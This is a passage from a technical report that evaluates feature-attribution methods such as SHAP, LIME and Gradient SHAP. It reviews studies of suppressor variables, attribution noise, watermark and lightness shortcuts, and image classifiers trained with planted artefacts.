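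*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. Both versions of SHAP give credit to x₂ whenever c is not zero. So does LIME, because its linear fit to a linear model approximately reproduces the weights. When c = 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature in magnitude.

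They also identify methods that give suppressors no credit. One, the *linear activation pattern*, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood-test example, this covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

This remedy removes credit from a feature that the model uses, and when correlations change, it may also give credit to one that the model ignores. For the earlier model f = x₁, which ignores x₂, the activation pattern is (1, r) if the features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. If a tag began to appear with shadows in the test data, an analyst who computed the pattern on that data would give credit to the tag even though the classifier ignores it.

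Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen proposed PatternLocal in 2025 to correct LIME-type methods. Any such correction that relies on covariances must estimate them from a data set, so its scores may change when the analyst switches from training to test data.

### A benchmark with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured how often explanations highlight suppressors. They generated 100 data sets for each of five signal strengths, with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in each set. A signal in the upper left and lower left distinguished two classes. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A model could use the upper right, which contained the distractor but not the signal, to remove the distractor from the upper left.

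They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set and explained the classifiers' predictions on the other 200. Accuracy was close to perfect when the signal was strongest. To evaluate an explanation method, they averaged each pixel's absolute score over the images and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

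LIME's median AUROC stayed at about 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost perfect. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features did moderately well. The activation pattern approached a perfect score. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that the classifier had to rely more on the upper right, the methods that highlighted suppressors did worse.

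The benchmark applies the association standard, so it measures how far we can treat an attribution as evidence about the target. LIME did badly on that measure, but its low score doesn't mean that it misdescribed the classifiers. The classifiers also gave weight to the upper right, so an explanation that reproduced a classifier exactly would have lost points.

### The dispute over suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that people take a highlighted feature to be one that affects the outcome. In one of their examples, a blood marker has different baselines in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can use sex to correct for the baseline, and a clinician who sees sex highlighted may conclude that it affects the risk of disease. A clinician who knows that sex doesn't affect the risk may wrongly reject a good model. Both mistakes seem likely to me,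 and SHAP and LIME explanations include no warning against them.

Haufe and colleagues even question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In their example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds the two features to recover the target y. When x₂ changes in the real world, x₁ changes by the opposite amount, so the model's output stays the same. They argue that understanding a model requires knowing how its training features depend on one another.

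Whether the suppressor x₂ affects the prediction depends on whether we change the patient or only the data. If the patient's baseline changes, both measurements change and the prediction stays the same. If a laboratory records the baseline incorrectly, only x₂ changes, and the prediction changes with it. Janzing and colleagues similarly distinguish between an object in the world and the numbers fed into a model. Faithfulness concerns how the model uses those numbers, so an explanation is correct to credit x₂.

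The credit is also useful when the dependence between features may change. Suppose the two blood tests no longer share a baseline at a new hospital, perhaps because they are done on different days. Each measurement still has noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the noise in the two tests is now independent. Subtracting x₂ then adds noise instead of removing it.

| Classifier | Accuracy with shared baseline | Accuracy with independent baselines |
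|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ − x₂ | 100% | 76% |
| Sign of x₁ | 84% | 84% |

The marginal SHAP score of x₂ is −x₂ in both hospitals. This shows that the prediction depends on x₂, but not whether subtracting x₂ helps or harms. An explanation that gave x₂ a score of zero would omit the reason the classifier failed.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping only the features that both have a high attribution and are associated with the target. If we test the association on the training data, this works quite well for spurious correlations. A shortcut passes both tests, while a tag that correlates with the target only at test time fails both if the model ignores it. But the compromise removes suppressors, including the one that caused the failure above. If we test the association on the new data instead, it also removes a shortcut whose correlation has disappeared, so it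 seems safer to report the attribution and the association separately.

### How much change random sampling alone produces

Kernel SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so their attributions can change even when the model and data stay the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this with a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people several times with different random seeds and used the differences between runs to estimate each method's noise level.

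He then replaced each person's exact age with a representative age for a range, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges of equal width or equal population. The forest stayed the same. This is a small change to one column, not a new correlation, but the comparison with the noise level would work the same way for either.

| | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per explanation | 1,500 combinations of features, with 40 background rows | 5,000 altered rows |
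| Repeats | 3 | 5 |
| Conditions in which the change in age's score exceeded the noise level | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The typical change in SHAP's score for age was between 2.4 and 59 times its noise level. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. Without the repeated runs, an analyst could have attributed LIME's changes in the other four conditions to the new age ranges. Those changes may still have been real, because Patel used the same seed before and after altering the ages, which should cancel some of the noise. The two methods also had different sampling budgets, so the comparison applies only to these settings.

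The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. Yet for 45% to 94%, the class stayed the same while SHAP's score for age changed by more than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. These changes are not necessarily errors, because the forest's predicted probability can change without crossing the threshold between classes, and a different background changes SHAP's starting point. Patel proves that altering the age column for Kernel SHAP is the same as explaining the original forest with altered ages in both the input and the background. The order of feature importance was much more stable than individual scores, with a median rank correlation above 0.979.

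Repeating an explanation with the same background also doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of background rows. With 40 rows chosen at random, the standard error of the average output is about 16% of the output's standard deviation. An analyst who compares a training background with a test background should therefore draw several samples from each. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from which rows were sampled.

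These results also matter for the smallest changes in Tan and colleagues' experiments. For example, the 0.4-point rise in the inversion score for LIME on text is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies when the text stays the same.

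## Watermarks that appear only in test images

Clark and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a conspicuous watermark instead of a single bright pixel in the corner. They trained some networks on watermarked photographs and others on clean ones, then explained all the networks' predictions on the same test images. Unlike Tan and colleagues' experiment, this allows a comparison between networks that had learned to use the feature and networks trained without it.

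In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues explained a classifier of horses and cars with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and they took this as evidence that the classifier relied on it. This well-known success for LRP prompted Clark and colleagues to ask whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

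### The watermark study

They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark, a logo with some text, covered 12% of the pixels and made them lighter. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel of brightness x became 1 − m(1 − x), with m between 0.2 and 0.4, so even a black pixel rose to at least 0.6.

In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a useful shortcut. In another, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They explained every test image twice, once with the watermark and once without.

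They tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which passes a modified gradient back through the network. They did not test LIME or Kernel SHAP, so their Gradient SHAP result is the closest we have to a direct result for the methods in this report.

The main measure is the *relative importance in the watermarked area*, or RIW:

RIW = (average |attribution| per pixel in the area) / (average |attribution| per pixel in the whole image)

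An RIW of 1 means the area gets no more attribution per pixel than the rest of the image. An RIW of 2 means the area, which covers 12% of the pixels, gets 24% of the total attribution.

If attributions mainly reflect what a network has learned about the class, RIW should be highest for the networks that learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the watermark might score highly because it acted as a suppressor or because it was new to the network. Their *salience hypothesis* is that the watermark scores highly because it stands out in the test image, regardless of what the network has learned.

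The table gives the results for Gradient SHAP, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Watermarks in training | RIW, test images with watermark | RIW, same images without it |
|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| On half of each class | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| None | 2.32 | 1.18 |

The area received roughly twice the average importance whenever it contained the watermark. Its importance was highest for networks trained without the watermark, higher even than for networks that had learned to use it. The other four methods showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment with the watermark in a random position.

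The presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in RIW for Gradient SHAP across all the networks. Among networks trained with a watermark, whether it was informative or uninformative explained only 2%. Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image dominate the attributions, largely regardless of the model. They had reason to suspect this because an earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), had found that popular methods often did no better than simple edge detectors at locating the features that mattered.

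The contrast between 63% and 2% makes training look less important than it was. Half of the images in the second calculation had no watermark, so training made little difference there, and the large gap between watermarked and clean images added to the total variation. From the published means and standard errors, we estimate that on watermarked images alone, training explains about 10% of the variation between networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks, and about 55% between networks trained with uninformative watermarks and with none.

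The 10% still means that a shortcut is hard to detect from an explanation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 68% of the time does a watermarked image explained for the shortcut networks have a higher RIW than one explained for the networks with uninformative watermarks, compared with 50% by chance. In addition, an auditor who treated a high RIW as a warning sign would first suspect the networks trained without watermarks.

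### How brightness affects the score

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP both multiply a pixel's gradient by its distance from the baseline. Clark and colleagues used a baseline of zero, which is a black image in their coding. A brighter pixel is farther from black, so it gets a larger attribution for the same gradient. If the average gradient for a pixel is 1 and the watermark raises its brightness from 0.3 to 0.8, its attribution also rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

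They left Captum's other settings at their defaults, so Gradient SHAP took five random samples and added no noise. With a single black baseline, this makes it a rough approximation of Integrated Gradients, which probably explains why the two methods gave nearly identical results. The experiment used no background data in the usual sense, so it can't show how SHAP would behave with a background of real photographs.

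We can estimate how much of the effect came from brightness. Clark and colleagues also calculated RIW using the raw pixel values in place of an explanation, and got 1.40 with the watermark. Gradient SHAP would give about the same figure if the average gradient were the same size at every pixel. Brightness alone could therefore account for 0.40 of the 0.67 by which RIW exceeded 1 in the networks trained with uninformative watermarks, but only 0.40 of the 1.32 in the networks trained without watermarks. The rest must come from the networks having larger gradients in the watermarked area or at brighter pixels.

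Brightness alone also can't produce an attribution. A pixel that doesn't affect the network's output has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is zero however bright it is.

Unlike Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution does not multiply by brightness. When Clark and colleagues added the watermark, Deconvolution's RIW rose less than half as much as Gradient SHAP's in all three groups of networks. Training explained 31% of the variation in Deconvolution's RIW across the groups, compared with 10% for Gradient SHAP. The methods differ in other ways too, but these results are what we would expect if the multiplication made Gradient SHAP's attributions depend more on the image and less on the network.

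### Reversing the colour coding

To find out whether the methods responded to brightness or to the watermark's sharp edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 standing for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered RIW in all three groups of networks. The effect also reversed for LRP-ε, a variant of LRP. Sarpong and Commey note that on some simple networks LRP-ε is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so its result may have reversed for the same reason. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the watermarked area more importance.

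Clark and colleagues conclude that Gradient SHAP is highly sensitive to raw pixel values. But reversing the pixel coding also changed the baseline, because zero now meant white. In the example below, the output rises by 1 for every increase of 1 in the pixel's value.

| Baseline | Attribution without watermark (brightness 0.3) | Attribution with watermark (brightness 0.8) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
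| Black | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| White | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The watermark changes the attribution by 0.5 with either baseline, the same as its effect on the output. But RIW uses absolute values, which rise from 0.3 to 0.8 with a black baseline and fall from 0.7 to 0.2 with a white one.

Reversing the coding would not have changed the Integrated Gradients attributions if Clark and colleagues had kept a black baseline and the network had given each picture the same output under both codings. The difference from the baseline and the gradient would both have changed sign, so their product would have stayed the same. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that the choice of baseline matters, but weak evidence for salience in the ordinary sense, because the watermark was equally conspicuous under both codings.

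A black baseline is realistic because many people use the default, but it may be a poor choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs. The score on DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better, was 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which changing the baseline from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most features' scores. They argue that this is a fault only if a researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

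When a watermark appears only in the test image, the natural baseline is the same photograph without it. Integrated Gradients would then give every pixel outside the watermark a score of zero, and the scores inside it would sum to the change in output that the watermark caused.

The black baseline also helps to explain an asymmetry that Clark and colleagues count against the methods. They expected the shortcut networks to give the watermark's area high importance in clean images too, because when a watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is as informative as its presence. But a clean image and a black image both lack the watermark, so comparing the two assigns no importance to its absence, just as SHAP gave the hospital tag a score of zero when every background image had one.

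### The lightness study

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. To create a shortcut, they darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. For comparison, they trained some networks on images where lightness was unrelated to the class and others on images of normal lightness only.

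Networks trained with the shortcut clearly relied on it, since their AUROC fell from 96.8 when it still held to 64.3 when lightness was unrelated to the class. The measure of importance was the lightness channel's attribution divided by the average for the three channels.

Gradient SHAP gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. This is expected with a black baseline, because Gradient SHAP multiplies the gradient by the image's distance from the baseline. Average lightness was 1/3 in darkened images, 1/2 in normal ones and 2/3 in lightened ones, so the same gradient would give a lightened image about twice the score of a darkened one.

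The shortcut networks used darkness as evidence of an animal, just as they used lightness as evidence of a vehicle. Yet Gradient SHAP gave the lightness channel less importance in a darkened image than in a normal one, which could mislead an auditor.

Deconvolution came closer to what an auditor would want. It gave the lightness channel more importance in both darkened and lightened images when the network had learned the shortcut, and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks. Gradient SHAP with a mid-grey baseline might also do better, because pixels in both darkened and lightened images are, on average, about a third farther from mid-grey than pixels in normal images. Clark and colleagues' published code can rescale lightness to a range of −1 to 1, which would make a zero baseline mid-grey, but their reported results use a range of 0 to 1.

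### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

The salience hypothesis would be most convincing if the watermark received high attributions in networks that did not respond to it, but the AUROC scores suggest that the networks trained without watermarks did respond to it.

| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each class | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
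| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

For networks trained without watermarks, the fall from 89.8 to 84.7 mentioned earlier occurred when the watermark was mostly on dogs. When half of each class had it, the score fell only to 87.1, although half of all images had watermarks in both cases. If the watermark had only hidden parts of the animals, we would expect similar falls. The larger fall suggests that the watermark also tended to push the output towards "cat".

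The standard deviation between these networks more than tripled, from 0.010 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the corner pixel, the networks' responses may have depended partly on their random starting weights.

A high attribution for the watermark is therefore at least partly faithful for these networks. Clark and colleagues expect the watermark to receive little attribution, unless novelty or salience raises it, because it was absent from training. But novelty can raise an attribution by changing the model's output, and the attribution then describes the model correctly. They do accept that novelty and the training data contribute somewhat.

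The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class provide better evidence for the salience hypothesis, because their scores barely changed across the three test sets, yet their RIW was 1.67. Individual watermark pixels may still have affected the output. For example, if part of a network subtracts one pixel from its neighbour to detect edges, and the watermark brightens both from 0.3 to 0.8, their attributions go from 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.8 and −0.8. The output stays at zero, but the total absolute attribution rises from 0.6 to 1.6. Each attribution is faithful, because changing either pixel alone would change the output, but adding up the absolute values makes the watermark seem important when its overall effect is zero.

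RIW also doesn't measure how strongly a network responds to the watermark. A network in which the watermark accounts for 0.2 out of a total attribution of 1 has the same RIW as one in which it accounts for 2 out of 10. The most useful addition would be the change in output caused by the added feature, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Clark and colleagues could calculate this change without training anything new.

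Earlier tests also give good reason to think that the attributions depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey report that Integrated Gradients passed a check that requires attributions to change substantially when experimenters replace a network's weights with random ones. Deconvolution, which looked better in the lightness study, failed that check.

With a black baseline and absolute values, Gradient SHAP highlights bright marks even if the network responds to them only slightly, so a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut. This undermines the reasoning in the horse example, even if that classifier did use the watermark. The evidence does not support the broader conclusion that Clark and colleagues draw.

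We can only predict how LIME and Kernel SHAP would behave. For a linear model, Kernel SHAP with black as the replacement colour scores a patch by summing each pixel's weight times its brightness, so the choice of baseline would matter in the same way. But opposite effects within a patch would cancel, which should reduce the score of a watermark with no overall effect. LIME by default replaces a patch with its average colour, which removes the lettering but leaves much of the added brightness, so it would probably respond more to the watermark's shape than to its brightness.

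### Comparing explanations when the prediction stays the same

Another way to separate the explainer's errors from the model's responses is to compare explanations only where the prediction did not change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) did this in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* for LIME, Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse map from a network's late layers. They altered about 70,000 images in five ways: rotating them by 15 degrees, shifting them by 20 pixels, brightening them, adding noise and compressing them. They excluded any pair of original and altered images for which the network's top class differed. None of the alterations adds a feature linked to the class, so the results concern the stability of explanations in general.

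The suite averages three measures of similarity between the two explanations, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with two of the measures converted into more familiar units.

| | Gradient SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity of the two maps | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rank correlation of the scores (from −1 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
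| Values shared by the two top 100s | About 7 | About 13 |
| Combined score | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Both methods look unstable, even though the predicted class was the same. LIME had the lowest combined score on all three image collections, while Grad-CAM had the highest, including 0.72 on ImageNet.

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate ImageNet scores for each alteration, and these don't fit the LIME score of 0.33 in the main results. Every LIME score in the supplement is higher than that, and they average about 0.42, compared with about 0.50 for Gradient SHAP. LIME does worse in both sets of results, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

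The filter also removed nearly all the images for three of the five alterations. On ImageNet, the networks kept their top class for 36% to 68% of rotated images and 70% to 73% of noisy ones, but for less than 0.1% of shifted, brightened or compressed ones. Moderate compression or a small shift usually changes only a minority of a standard network's predictions, so these low figures may indicate a fault in how the images were processed. Only the results for rotation and noise are based on a reasonable number of images.

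Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point that is 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, and the suite appears to compare the explanation maps without rotating one back to align them. An explanation would therefore seem unstable even if it followed a dog's ear perfectly.

The top-100 measure is poorly suited to LIME. LIME divided each image into about 100 patches and gave every pixel in a patch the same score. With three colour channels, an average patch contains about 1,500 equal values, so which values count as the top 100 depends on how the software breaks ties. LIME's random sampling also lowers its scores, and the suite does not account for differences between repeated runs on the same image.

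Even with these problems fixed, the filter would only partly separate errors in the explainer from changes in the model's output. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 55% probability of pneumonia without the hospital's tag and 95% with it. The predicted class stays the same, so the pair passes the filter. But the tag raised the probability by 40 percentage points, so a faithful explanation should change a great deal, and the suite would count that change as instability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that confidence can shift while the class stays the same, and suggest limiting that shift as a future improvement. They also point out that a stable explanation can be wrong.

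*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* proposes a finer comparison, which measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the model's output or internal representation. A model can reach the same output for different reasons, which was the problem noted for Bhatt and colleagues' measure of stability, and including the internal representation helps with this.

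## Image models trained to rely on a planted artefact

Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps can highlight a watermark even when the network never saw one in training. Explanations can also miss an artefact that the network did learn to use. Since 2020, researchers have tested for this by planting artefacts in training images. Their main difficulty has been making sure that the network relies only on the artefact.

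### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a photograph of sky and every dog onto a photograph of a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these images could tell sky from forest with 97% accuracy with no animals in the images, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, to compare the explanations from 15 methods with two ideal maps. The first ideal map gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The second also gives the animal no credit, but weights the background by the attributions the same method produces when the animal is missing.

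| Ideal map | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Range for all 15 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to the background | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| Background weighted by the method's own attributions | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a spurious background. The high scores in the second row are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they mostly measure whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal. The method that scored 0.98 in that row scored only 0.08 against the first map.

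Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. The 97% therefore shows that the background was enough for a correct prediction, but not that the network ignored the animals. An explanation that gave the animals some credit would have scored lower, even though it may have been faithful. Cutting out a dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the dog's outline is still available to the network.

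### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making everything except the artefact useless for predicting the label. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect photographs of two bird species that networks often confuse.
2. Give each photograph a new label, positive or negative, by tossing a coin.
3. Alter the photographs with positive labels, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
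4. Train a network to predict the new labels.

After the coin tosses, the bird can't be used to predict the label, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. The probability of getting at least 95% of the 200 test images for a pair of species right by luck is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with that accuracy must be using the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of alteration: blurring the edges of the image, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, replacing random pixels in a stripe with noise, and adding a watermark. The watermark consisted of "IMG" and four random digits, at a random position within a rectangle.

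They measured the *attribution percentage*, the share of all attribution that falls within the region the alteration can affect:

Attr% = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels in the region / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

For the watermark, the region is the whole rectangle, even if the image being explained has no watermark, because a network may predict "negative" when the rectangle is empty. Nothing outside the region helps to predict the label, so Zhou and colleagues expected close to 100% of the credit to fall inside it, whatever its size. An explanation that spread credit evenly over the image would give the region only a percentage equal to its share of the image.

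### How much credit the altered region received

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks of a standard convolutional design, ResNet-34, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They explained these networks with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and two methods based on plain gradients.

SHAP did best, but on average it gave only 69% of the attribution to the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. This is far better than chance, but nearly a third of the attribution still went to parts of the image unrelated to the label. The results also depended strongly on the type of alteration, and no method consistently came close to 100%.

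They tested Gradient SHAP, with the whole test set as background data. Comparing images with real photographs makes this test more realistic than Clark and colleagues', which used a black baseline, but we can't tell from it how Kernel SHAP would have done.

A faithful explanation could also give the watermark somewhat less than 100% of the credit, because accuracy depends only on the predicted class. Suppose the watermark moves a network's log-odds up by 3 when present and down by 3 when absent, while the rest of the image moves them by at most 1. The network always predicts the right label, yet a faithful explanation would give up to 25% of the credit to the rest of the image. Changing the bird while keeping the watermark, and measuring how much the output changes, would show how much of the missing 31% has this cause.

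There may also be a bias in the other direction, since Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a watermark may attract credit partly because of its pixel values. But when Zhou and colleagues followed the networks during training, SHAP's percentage for the watermark rose fairly consistently with test accuracy. This suggests that SHAP was at least partly tracking the network's growing reliance on the watermark. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

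### Visibility and partly informative labels

To test the effect of visibility, Zhou and colleagues applied each alteration to the same region at five strengths. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. If a network relies entirely on the watermark at every size, the percentage should stay near 100. But SHAP's percentage rose with the watermark's size, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. SHAP was therefore least helpful for small watermarks, which people are also most likely to overlook.

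Random labels are unrealistic, since a real shortcut usually appears alongside other features that help predict the target. Zhou and colleagues therefore varied r, the probability that a photograph keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1. When r is 0.8, a network could reach 80% accuracy by using the bird and 100% by using the alteration. Different networks may combine the two differently, so we can no longer say exactly how much attribution the altered region should get.

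They instead derived a minimum from the Shapley value, with accuracy as the payoff. With neither source of information, accuracy is 50%. For r = 0.8 and a perfect network, averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

- altered region: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- rest of the image: ½ [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The region should therefore get at least 70% of the credit, and more if the network uses the bird less. In general, the minimum is 1.5 − r. SHAP's percentage for the watermark fell as r rose, as we would expect if the networks used the birds more. For the other alterations, even SHAP showed no such trend.

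This minimum is a good test of faithfulness when r is near 0.5, but a poor one when r is near 1. At r = 1, the bird and the watermark each predict the label perfectly, so a network could ignore the watermark. A faithful explanation would then attribute 0% to the watermark, but the formula requires at least 50%, because Zhou and colleagues calculate accuracy "given only the watermark" from the relation between watermark and label in the data, much as the conditional value function does. They note that this is somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

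### When the artefact is missing

In the watermark experiment, the presence of a watermark determined the positive predictions and its absence determined the negative ones, but the methods often detected its presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect a watermark and predicts the negative class by default otherwise. They add that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

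A network might output 1 if an image has a watermark and 0 otherwise. When LIME explains an image without a watermark, the network outputs 0 for every altered copy, unless an alteration happens to resemble a watermark. Every coefficient is then zero, including the one for the empty corner where the watermark would be.

SHAP can attribute a prediction to the watermark's absence only if some background images have the watermark. The table gives the watermarked area's score when SHAP treats that area as one feature.

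| Background data | Image with watermark | Image without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No image has the watermark | 1 | 0 |
| Half the images have it | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Every image has it | 0 | −1 |

This matters when an artefact disappears after training. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict pneumonia from the hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and the hospital stops using tags. The classifier now misses many cases of pneumonia, and an auditor uses LIME to explain some of them. The classifier missed them because the corner is empty, but neither LIME nor SHAP with a background of new, untagged images can identify that. The auditor should use training images as the background for SHAP, or explain old images that still have the tag.

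Tests of other methods suggest how much harder an artefact is to detect when it is absent from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of an automobile. The highest point of a plain gradient map fell in that corner for 96% of images with the square, but only 56% of clean images. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. Both methods use gradients, so they can highlight an empty corner without a reference image that contains the square.

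In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) measured how much an explanation reveals about a network's reliance on an artefact. They trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, 100 that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from a single explanation, and tested it on networks left out of its training. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with attribution maps. Chance accuracy is 50%.

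| Image being explained | Square in corner | Vertical stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class linked to the artefact, artefact present | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Class linked to the artefact, artefact absent | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Other class, artefact present | 92% | 87% | 68% |
| Other class, artefact absent | 59% | 69% | 61% |

The second row covers untagged patients with pneumonia, where accuracy was only slightly lower than in the first row. So explanations can contain a good deal of information about an artefact that is absent from the image. However, the classifier learned to recognise this information from 140 networks whose reliance on the artefact was known. An auditor usually has one network and doesn't know what to look for.

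Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, examine the training images as well. They start from a test prediction and look for the training images that influenced it most, by comparing how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on each image. They then calculate which pixels of an influential training image most affect this comparison. The resulting map can highlight a patch in a training image even if the test image has none. They report finding patch-based shortcuts that conventional attributions missed.

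### Checking reliance on each image

In *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), Sun, Koch and Baumgartner trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They kept the original labels, so the networks could also use the heart, but they evaluated the explanations only on images where the artefact changed the predicted class. Such a change is more direct evidence that a network relies on the artefact than overall accuracy is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a similar check, which adds the artefact to clean images and measures the probability of the class linked to it.

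Sun and colleagues scored each explanation by the share of the artefact's pixels that it ranked among the top 10% in the image. SHAP performed best of the five methods, including LIME, that they applied to an ordinary network. It did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Their version of SHAP scores whole patches, and a patch is more likely to cover a small tag completely than a long line.

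They also expected an ideal explanation to score zero for networks trained without the artefact. But they kept only images where the artefact changed the prediction, so the objection to Tan and colleagues' experiment applies here too. The objection weakens the criticism of methods that highlighted the artefact in those networks, but not the evidence that SHAP can find a tag that a network has learned to use.

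### Networks with weights set by hand

Even label reassignment can't show which part of an artefact a network uses. A network might recognise the watermark by the letters "IMG" and ignore the digits. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed data in which objects at the centre and at the edge of each image were both relevant. Their trained network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. They therefore argue that a reliable ground truth requires designing the network as well as the data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a toolkit for testing explanations, follows the same principle.

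In their main test, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer convolutional network by hand so that it would identify the most common foreground colour in an image. To recognise a colour, the network first has to recognise whole numbers. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number x, the function

g(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference g(x, N − 1) − g(x, N) is therefore 1 only if x equals N. The network does this for a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results and subtracts 2. After another ReLU, the total is 1 only if all three values match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of the competing colours lower it, so Zhang and colleagues know both which pixels matter and in which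 direction.

They tested DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. It passed their test for finding the relevant pixels, but failed when they considered positive and negative contributions separately. It gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. An error like this on the hospital tag could leave an auditor unsure whether the tag had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The attribution percentage can't detect such errors because it uses absolute values.

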